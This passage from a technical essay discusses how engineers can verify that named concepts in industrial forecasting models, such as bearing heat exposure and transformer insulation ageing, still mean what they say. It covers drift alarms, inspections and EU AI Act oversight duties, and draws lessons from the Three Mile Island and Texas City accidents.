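The operators also relied on a second indirect measure, the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure. They had been trained to maintain a certain level there and feared that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the supply alone. The misleading light contributed by hiding the fault that would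 have explained the other readings, but it was not enough to destroy the core by itself.

The investigators found many other causes. The operators' training was deficient, and the emergency procedure for a stuck valve was unclear. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The manufacturer and the regulator had failed to pass on a warning from the Davis-Besse plant, where the same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977. The President's Commission accepts that the operators could have kept the accident small, but argues that "operator error" does not address the accident's fundamental causes.

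A monitoring model that sets exposure to zero when someone closes a work order works like this light. Both present an instruction or a record as a physical condition. People stop distinguishing the instruction or record from the actual condition because they usually match.

Neither accident involved a learned model, so they can't show how often a neural network would mislead an engineer in this way. Investigators also choose disasters to study, and rarely write long reports about false readings that somebody catches in time. But false level readings are a known problem. The Safety Board cites a review of 900 distillation tower malfunctions by the engineer Henry Kister, who found that faulty level measurement and control were the main causes of overfilling. An error in a learned concept might also be harder to investigate afterwards. The physics of buoyancy explains why the transmitter read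 78 per cent, but an investigator would have no comparable formula for an exposure value from a neural network.

### How far alarms, redundancy and inspection help

A plant manager could reply that no sensible plant relies on one number to decide when to replace a bearing. This is a good reply to the sensor example, because a second thermometer would read 95 °C on the first day and reveal the error. If a crew opened the bearing for inspection every 14 days, on days 14, 28 and 42, the false exposure could delay its replacement by at most 12 days, as long as the wear was visible. A rule to replace every bearing after 40 days, whatever the screen showed, would cap the true exposure at 4,800 degree-hours. The Davis-Besse incident also supports the reply. The plant was running at only 9 per cent power, a backup valve was closed about 20 minutes after the fault began, and there were no serious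 consequences.

A backup protects less when the cause of a wrong reading can also disable the backup. Suppose a reading is wrong in one startup out of 100, and a backup alarm fails in one out of 20. If the failures are independent, both happen in one startup out of 2,000. If half of the wrong readings come from neglected maintenance that also disables the alarm, both happen in about one out of 190. Texas City was closer to the second case. The tower had a sight glass, a window for viewing the liquid, but it had been too dirty to use for years. Leaking valves had prevented technicians from removing the transmitter for repair, and probably from cleaning the glass. The technicians also needed a clean glass to calibrate the transmitter.

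A learned model can create a similar dependence without any neglect. If a plant trains a second network on data from the same temperature sensor, that network will probably also show about 60 per cent on day 30. The engineer might take the agreement as confirmation, much as the operator at Texas City took the silent alarm as confirmation.

Testing a backup doesn't always reveal that it is broken. Technicians at Texas City regularly tested an alarm on the drum below the vent stack by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This confirmed that the alarm responded to a raised float, but not that the float would rise with the liquid. Investigators later found that the float had a hole in it and was full of liquid. Similarly, an engineer who types 3,600 into the monitoring software to see whether a warning appears is testing the warning but not the sensor.

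The Safety Board reproduces a ranking of safeguards by reliability from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. Passive measures, such as storing less of a dangerous substance, rank highest, followed by active ones, such as automatic shutdowns, and then procedures that depend on people. A display of heat exposure belongs with the procedures, because it protects the machine only if someone reads it correctly and acts. The Texas City tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level, so its safety depended on the operator understanding the screen. An automatic temperature limit would be harder to defeat, but it would not replace the exposure display, because a limit of 110 °C, for example, would never stop a machine that wears out slowly at 95 °C.

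That leaves scheduled inspections and replacements as the main protection against slow wear, and a plant that buys a forecasting model hopes to do fewer of them. At Texas City, a safety review had cited the level transmitter and its alarm as reasons why overfilling was not a credible risk, but the refinery never put them on its list of critical instruments. A maintenance planner could make the same mistake with the bearing. The screen shows 84 per cent on day 42, and the planner could take that as a good reason to cancel the inspection that would have revealed the error.

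## How engineers can check that a concept still means what it says

No single test can confirm what a concept means, so engineers need several. Testing the model's arithmetic won't reveal a badly mounted sensor, and a second sensor won't reveal that a degree-hour now causes more wear than it used to. Before the model goes into service, an engineer can define the concept, compare it with later measurements, test its physical behaviour and correct it by hand. After that, she needs a second estimate, an alarm and regular inspections for as long as the machine runs.

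### Defining the concept in writing

The first check needs no model. The engineer writes down what the number stands for, precisely enough for a colleague to measure it without asking her. For the accumulated heat exposure of the example bearing, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Degree-hours above 90 °C |
| Object | The bearing now in the machine, since its installation |
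| Measurement | Thermometer on the outer ring, one reading every 10 minutes |
| Valid range | 60 to 105 °C, the range in the training records |
| Reset | Only when a technician confirms a new bearing |

A concept's value can depend on the time step used to calculate it. De Felice and colleagues note that a concept may use coarser or finer time steps than the readings. Suppose the bearing's temperature alternates every half hour between 85 and 95 °C. A program that adds up each reading's excess over 90 °C calculates 2.5 degree-hours per hour, while one that first averages each hour gets 90 °C and calculates no excess.

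With this record, the engineer can notice when two programs use different definitions. Software can also compare each reading with the valid range and mark the exposure as unverified when the bearing reaches 110 °C. The screen at Texas City gave no such sign when the liquid rose above the transmitter's span. But the record can't show whether the model follows the definition.

### Comparing the state with later measurements

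For the second check, the engineer takes records from machines that the model never saw in training. She picks a starting time, gives the model all the data up to that point, and compares its exposure values for later times with the true ones. She repeats this from many starting times, including some late in a machine's life, and for several horizons, such as an hour, a day and a week.

The engineer should run each comparison in three ways. In the invented example below, the true exposure starts at 100. The machine then runs at 95 °C for 24 hours, which raises the true exposure to 220.

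| What the model receives after the start | Its value a day later | What the error measures |
|---|---|---|
| All new readings, with a fresh estimate every hour | 219 | The encoder's estimate of the present |
| The new temperatures, but no fresh estimate of the exposure | 196 | The rule that carries the exposure forward |
| Nothing | 160 | That rule, plus wrong expectations about the temperature |

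An engineer who tried only the first version would approve this model. The second version shows that the model adds 4 degree-hours per hour instead of 5, which matters as soon as she uses the model to forecast.

The engineer also needs the longer horizons, because models with the same small error after one step can differ widely after 60. How the error grows helps her find the cause. If it levels off, the effect of past heat may be gradually fading in the model. Steady growth suggests a wrong hourly amount, and accelerating growth suggests that the error feeds back into itself.

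An engineer can compare a wear concept with the actual wear only where somebody has measured the part. De Felice and colleagues suggest labelling every nth time step to save work, and for a bearing it is natural to label at each inspection.

This check can't distinguish between two quantities that coincide in the test records, such as exposure and running hours on machines that always ran at 95 °C.

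### Testing physical behaviour

The engineer can separate such quantities by feeding the model made-up temperature histories. The table shows how a correct model and three faulty ones respond.

| Made-up history | Correct model | Adds 5 per running hour | Loses 10% per hour | Counts half the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of 15, then 10 hours at 80 °C | 15 | 65 | 5.2 | 15 |
| Exposure of 0, then 10 hours at 95 °C | 50 | 50 | 32.6 | 25 |
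| Exposure of 0, then 10 hours at 100 °C | 100 | 50 | 65.1 | 50 |

The first row tests the rule that a machine's exposure doesn't change while it is below the limit. Two of the faulty models fail this test. The other two rows test the rule that more heat never adds less exposure, and all three faulty models pass. The model that counts half the excess passes both tests, so the engineer can catch it only by comparing its totals with the exact values. Engineers should therefore test exact values wherever the definition supplies them.

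For wear she usually has only the qualitative rules, so she can miss an error of scale. Even those rules need some thought, because although more heat can't reduce exposure, by definition, a bearing whose grease is stiff when cold might wear more slowly as it warms up.

The engineer should also test how the model handles bearing replacements. Exposure and wear must reset to zero when a new bearing is confirmed. They must not change because a work order was closed without that confirmation, or because a long cool period resembles a replacement.

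De Felice and colleagues propose going beyond tests on made-up histories by using model checking, a computer science method that proves whether a system can ever violate a stated property. The proof covers every possible history, including those nobody thought to test. Such a proof is easy for a rule that can only add to the exposure, but De Felice and colleagues report none for a trained network.

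Engineers feed made-up histories directly into the model, bypassing the sensor, so these tests can't show whether the sensor works. A failure on an impossible history, such as a jump from 20 to 150 °C within a minute, matters less than a failure on an ordinary one.

### Correcting the concept by hand

If the rest of the model uses a concept as its name suggests, replacing a wrong value for that concept with the value found by inspection should improve the forecast. In the turbofan study by Forest and colleagues, such corrections improved forecasts in the hybrid and embedding models but not in the strict ones.

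Suppose the exposure entry in the monitoring model always shows twice the true exposure, and training has halved the decoder's weight on it to compensate. With the invented numbers used earlier, a true exposure of 15 appears as 30 and still gives the correct failure probability of 17 per cent, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the error. But when the engineer enters the true value of 15, the probability drops to 9 per cent. The forecast gets worse even though her measurement is correct, because the decoder's weight was fitted to the doubled values.

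Improvements also need checking, because every correction in the turbofan study moved a concept's value in the same direction. A fairer trial would include inspections that find a healthy part and set the concept's value to 0.

Forest and colleagues mention that experts can also set a concept to different levels to see what the remaining life would be. The engineer can use this to test the concept without an inspection. She sets the wear to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, keeps everything else the same, and checks that the forecast life gets shorter at each step. If the forecast barely changes, it depends on something other than the named wear, and the leakage measures described earlier can help her estimate how much.

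An engineer who corrects an exposure value should check it again an hour later and a week later. A model that re-estimates the exposure every hour, like the one De Felice and colleagues sketch, would overwrite the correction at the next reading unless the software stores it.

### A second estimate from different inputs

Once the model is in service, engineers need something to compare it with between inspections. Power transformers are a good example because there is a published formula for how heat ages them. Their windings have paper insulation and sit in oil. According to *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), decay of this insulation is the main way such transformers fail. The insulation ages fastest at the hottest point of the winding, called the hot spot.

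The formula comes from C57.91, a loading guide published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). It gives the speed of ageing relative to a hot spot of 110 °C:

F = exp[ 15,000/383 − 15,000/(θ + 273) ]

Here θ is the hot-spot temperature in °C, and 383 is 110 °C in kelvin. At 110 °C the two terms are equal, so F = exp(0) = 1. At 120 °C the terms are 39.164 and 38.168, and F = exp(0.997) = 2.71. This value matches the table in *Fuzzy logic applied to the diagnosis of technical conditions of distribution transformers*, which also gives 6.98 at 130 °C. *Machine Learning Applications in Estimating Transformer Loss of Life* (2017) reports that the 2011 edition of the guide sets the normal life of the insulation in distribution transformers at 180,000 hours. The insulation would therefore last about 20.5 years at a constant 110 °C and about 7.6 years at a constant 120 °C.

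Before comparing this estimate with a model's concept, the engineer should check that both measure the same thing. Suppose one transformer spends a day at 120 °C, and another spends 12 hours at 130 °C and 12 hours at 110 °C. Each accumulates 240 degree-hours above 110 °C, but the ageing formula gives 65 hours of ageing for the first and 96 for the second. A difference between a degree-hour total and the formula's result therefore doesn't show that either is wrong.

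The reference temperature also depends on the type of paper. The 110 °C figure applies to paper that the manufacturer has treated to resist heat. For untreated paper, *Impact of Reactive Power Assumptions on Physics-Informed Assessment of Transformer Ageing* (Lu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule in which the ageing factor is 1 at 98 °C and doubles with every 6 °C rise. At 110 °C, the factor is therefore 4 for untreated paper, compared with 1 for treated paper.

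### Whether the second estimate is independent

The formula needs a hot-spot temperature, which the engineer can estimate or measure. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Transformer Condition Monitoring* (2025) describes a neural network that is constrained by the equations of heat flow and also takes in the measured temperature at the top of the oil. If the forecasting model uses the same oil thermometer, a fault in the thermometer will cause errors in both. *Leveraging Sensory Data in Estimating Transformer Lifetime* (2017) proposes a separate sensor on the winding, which would avoid this problem. But *Residual-based Attention Physics-informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Ageing Assessment of Transformers* (2024) notes that measuring the hot spot is expensive and requires special equipment, such as optical fibres. It also warns that underestimating the hot-spot temperature may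 lead to less cooling, which makes the transformer age faster.

Lu and colleagues calculate the hot spot from the electrical load and the air temperature, without an oil thermometer. Under a steady load, their equations reduce to

θ = θₐ + A · [ (1 + R·K²)/(1 + R) ]ˣ + B · Kʸ

where θₐ is the air temperature and K is the current as a fraction of the rated current. A is the rise of the oil above the air at rated current, and B is the further rise from the oil to the hot spot. R, x and y are constants of the transformer. Take invented values of θₐ = 30, A = 55, B = 25, R = 4, x = 0.8 and y = 1.6. At the rated current the hot spot is then at 110 °C.

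This estimate can also be wrong, because many network operators don't measure the current in small transformers. They infer it from the useful power and an assumed power factor, which is the useful power divided by the product of voltage and current. Lu and colleagues found that assuming a constant 0.95 biases the assessment of a transformer's health. If the true power factor is 0.92, a value they use as a test case for heat pumps, the same useful power requires 3 per cent more current. With the invented values, the hot spot rises to 113.6 °C and the paper ages 45 per cent faster than the operator calculates. When the two estimates disagree, the error may therefore be in the second one.

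Agreement between the model and a second estimate can also mislead. Li and colleagues trained their railway model to reproduce real track measurements, so a match with such measurements is weak evidence that its estimate of the hidden damage is right. The engineer should not use her second estimate to train the model.

Two estimates that use the same ageing formula will share any error in it. According to the 2005 minutes of an IEEE committee, the original equations came mostly from tests on sealed tubes with less than 0.5 per cent moisture, which misleads users about how fast working transformers age. Committee members proposed extra factors for moisture and oxygen. A wet transformer could age much faster than both estimates show, and only a test of the paper or the oil would reveal it.

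### An alarm that adds up small gaps

Two estimates never agree exactly, so the engineer needs a rule for when to act on a difference. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the daily gaps after subtracting an allowance for ordinary disagreement:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gap − allowance)

The alarm sounds when the sum S exceeds a limit. S never falls below zero, so a long period of good agreement can't offset a later problem.

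Take the earlier bearing whose thermometer reads 2 °C low. The model adds 72 degree-hours a day, but a second thermometer shows that the bearing gains 120, so the average gap is 48. With an allowance of 24 and a limit of 100, the average sum develops as follows:

| Day | Second thermometer works correctly | Both estimates use the faulty thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 72 | 0 |
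| 4 | 96 | 0 |
| 5 | 120 (alarm) | 0 |

With two separate thermometers, the engineer learns of the fault on about day 5. Without the comparison, she would have replaced the bearing 20 days late. If both estimates use the faulty thermometer, each adds 72 degree-hours a day, so the gap between them is zero and the alarm never sounds.

Real gaps vary from day to day. If they average 48 with a standard deviation of 10, the alarm sounds by day 4 in about 40% of cases, because the average sum is already 96 by then.

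Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on radio networks, cites the standard result that the average time between false alarms grows at least roughly as eʰ, where h is the limit on a standardised scale, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to h. If the gaps are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then h = 48 · limit/σ² for this alarm.

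| Standard deviation of the daily gap | Limit | Day on which the average sum passes the limit | Average time between false alarms, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100 | 5 | 11 years |
| 40 | 100 | 5 | 20 days |
| 40 | 200 | 9 | 400 days |

An engineer with noisy estimates should therefore double the limit and accept four more days of delay. The calculation is optimistic, though, because gaps on successive days are rarely independent. A heatwave that disturbs one thermometer for a week can cause a false alarm on its own.

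This alarm usually misses a steady gap smaller than the allowance. If the display falls behind by 20 degree-hours a day, it will be 600 degree-hours too low after 30 days, a sixth of the bearing's permitted exposure. The alarm as written also responds only when the model reads too low. A reading that is too high can stop a healthy machine, so the engineer should run a second sum with the sign reversed.

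### How well such alarms perform

Evaluations of drift detectors usually report the average delay, the share of changes missed and the frequency of false alarms. Each figure is misleading without the others. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, applied several detectors to the errors of three classifiers on the same artificial data, which changed gradually. The results for CUSUM, in numbers of data points, were:

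| Classifier | Average delay | Changes missed | Average distance between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, a simple probability model | 2,858 | 60% | 91,195 |
| Decision tree | 975 | 40% | 70,801 |
| Decision tree that adapts to change | 841 | 30% | 28,891 |

Another detector, DDM, which tracks increases in the error rate, gave a false alarm every 238,456 points with the first classifier and every 1,408 with the second, so a plant can't assume that a detector will perform as published when it monitors a different model. With the adaptive tree, DDM also had the shortest average detection delay in the comparison, 358 points, but that average excludes the 80 per cent of changes it missed.

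Iovine and colleagues found that detectors generally did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones across their full benchmark of 10 detectors and 16 datasets. This weakness is a problem for monitoring wear and slowly failing sensors, because both produce gradual changes.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and compared 14 detectors. SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best. The test differs from monitoring a plant in two ways. First, the researchers shuffled the data beforehand to remove changes they didn't know about. This also removed seasonal patterns, so the test would not penalize a detector that raises a false alarm every summer. Second, they counted the permitted delay from the end of a gradual change. If a sensor drifts for 60 days and the permitted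 delay is 10 days, an alarm on day 65 counts as correct, although the display has been wrong for two months.

They choose a detector's settings by tuning it on all datasets but one and testing it on the one left out. A plant could usefully do the same with its machines, so that no machine's data is used to set the limit for judging that machine.

Both benchmarks tested classifiers, not models that track wear. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) deals with faulty physical sensors, which is closer to the engineer's problem. It counts only the first alarm on each sensor, since that alarm makes someone open a repair ticket. An alarm before the fault begins is false, even if the sensor fails later. It then compares methods by their delay and false alarms at the same rate of missed faults, so a detector can't look fast just by missing the difficult cases.

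False alarms become more frequent as a plant monitors more concepts. If each of 20 concepts has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per day, at least one will sound on 18 per cent of days, assuming they are independent. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that engineers begin to ignore or disable alarms when there are too many. In its simulations of 30-day monitoring, stricter limits for each test reduced false alarms but often made the tests less sensitive. It also found that the population stability index, a common measure that compares how readings are spread across a set of ranges, often gave false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples. A plant that takes hourly readings needs more than eight days to collect that many.

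### Inspections and re-anchoring

An inspection gives the engineer a value that depends on neither thermometer. She can use it to re-anchor the model, meaning that she replaces the stored value with a better one and lets the model continue from there. If the inspection is itself uncertain, she can combine the two:

new value = model value + k · (inspected value − model value)

with k = M²/(M² + I²), where M and I are the standard errors of the model and the inspection. Suppose the model shows a wear of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.20, and the inspector finds 0.90 with a standard error of 0.05. Then k is 0.94 and the new value is 0.88.

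An engineer can correct the wear value by inspecting the bearing, but she can't correct exposure this way because a bearing carries no visible record of its degree-hours. She has to repair the temperature log and recalculate the total. If wear turns out higher than expected, raising the exposure until it explains the wear would make the displayed values look consistent, but the exposure number would no longer measure degree-hours.

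Re-anchoring corrects the current value but not the cause of the error. Because the thermometer still reads 2 °C low, the displayed exposure again falls behind the true exposure by 48 degree-hours a day. If the crew corrects it every 14 days, the error reaches 672 degree-hours before each correction, or 19 per cent of the permitted exposure.

The engineer should keep the corrections because they are useful evidence. If the model is as likely to be too high as too low, five upward corrections in a row will happen by chance only once in 32 times. Such a run suggests a fault in the sensor or the wear rule, even when both continuous estimates agree.

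Inspectors also need to open some machines that the model has not flagged. Under Forest and colleagues' rule, an operator checks only flagged components, so the operator never finds the ones the model missed. If 5 per cent of the unflagged machines are worn, a random sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the plant would need to open 59, so small plants will have to collect this evidence over several years.

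### How early replacement biases the labels

Plants replace parts before they fail, which distorts the data for the next model. Suppose five bearings would last 20, 25, 40, 50 and 65 days, an average of 40. The plant replaces every bearing that reaches day 30, so it records two failures and three replacements.

- If an analyst records the replacements as failures, the average life appears to be 27 days.
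- If she leaves them out, it appears to be 22.5 days.
- If she records that three bearings lasted at least 30 days, she has made no false claim, and survival analysis can use the records. But they still can't show what happens after day 30.

Either of the first two mistakes can reinforce itself. A model that has learned from lives of 27 days recommends earlier replacement, so the next set of records contains even shorter lives. When a false high reading leads the plant to replace a good bearing, nothing fails, and everyone concludes that the warning worked.

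The simplest remedy is to measure the wear on every removed part, whether or not it has failed. This gives the engineer a label for wear and shows her which warnings were false. To learn how long bearings last after day 30, the plant could run some of the removed ones to failure on a test rig or in a machine where a failure does little harm.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that two estimates disagree, not which one is wrong. The engineer can narrow down the cause by checking the cheapest and most common possibilities first:

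1. She marks the concept as unverified on the screen and decides whether the machine can keep running. Until she finds the cause, a fixed temperature limit and more frequent inspections take the place of the concept.
2. She holds a calibrated thermometer against the part. If it disagrees with the installed sensor, the sensor needs repair.
3. She recalculates the exposure from the temperature log, the current limit and the replacement records. If the result differs from the display, the fault lies in the model's state, its settings or a work order.
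4. If the exposure is right, she has the part inspected. More wear than the model predicted points to the rule that links exposure to wear.
5. If the part agrees with the model, she looks for the error in the second estimate, such as an outdated power factor.

Retraining comes last, because a network retrained on readings from a faulty thermometer learns to treat them as normal. De Felice and colleagues argue that when a model's mechanisms are named, a person can repair a faulty one without retraining the rest. This is an advantage if the mechanisms are as separate as the design intends.

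After replacing the thermometer, the engineer also has to correct the recorded heat exposure. When the alarm sounds on day 5, the display shows 360 degree-hours and the true exposure is 600. The new thermometer stops the gap from growing, but the display will stay 240 degree-hours too low for the rest of the bearing's life unless she adds the missing amount. To do this, she needs to know when the error began, and the last day on which the cumulative sum was zero is a reasonable first estimate. She should then repeat the comparisons and the physical tests before removing the warning from the screen.

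### What standards and EU law require

Technical standards are less demanding than this procedure. ISO's guidelines on prognostics cover the forecast and how confident an engineer can be in it, but a model could predict a failure date well even if its "exposure" concept actually measured running hours. Such standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding.

The transformer formula comes from an IEEE guide, which suggests methods but sets no requirements. IEEE (2026) lists a new edition, C57.91-2025, published on 5 March 2026 to replace the 2011 edition. According to the IEEE Power and Energy Society's page *IEEE C57.91 Guide for Loading Mineral-Oil-Immersed Transformers and Step-Voltage Regulators*, the revision covers the main thermal model. A plant that calculates hot spots with the 2011 method should note the edition in its definition of the concept, because switching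 to the new one may make the displayed ageing jump without any change in the transformer.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act creates legal duties mainly for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment. A model that triggers the protective shutdown of a transformer could well qualify, but one that only helps a planner decide when to order bearings probably doesn't.

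Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Named concepts could help with all of this, as long as the names are still accurate. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must monitor its operation, report serious incidents and assign competent people to oversee it. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning in service to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Labels from early replacements could plausibly create such a loop.

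These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

None of these articles prescribes a horizon test, an independent estimate or a cumulative sum, so each plant has to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. Article 26 requires users to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but an engineer recalculating the exposure of a bearing that has run for three years needs the temperature log for all three.
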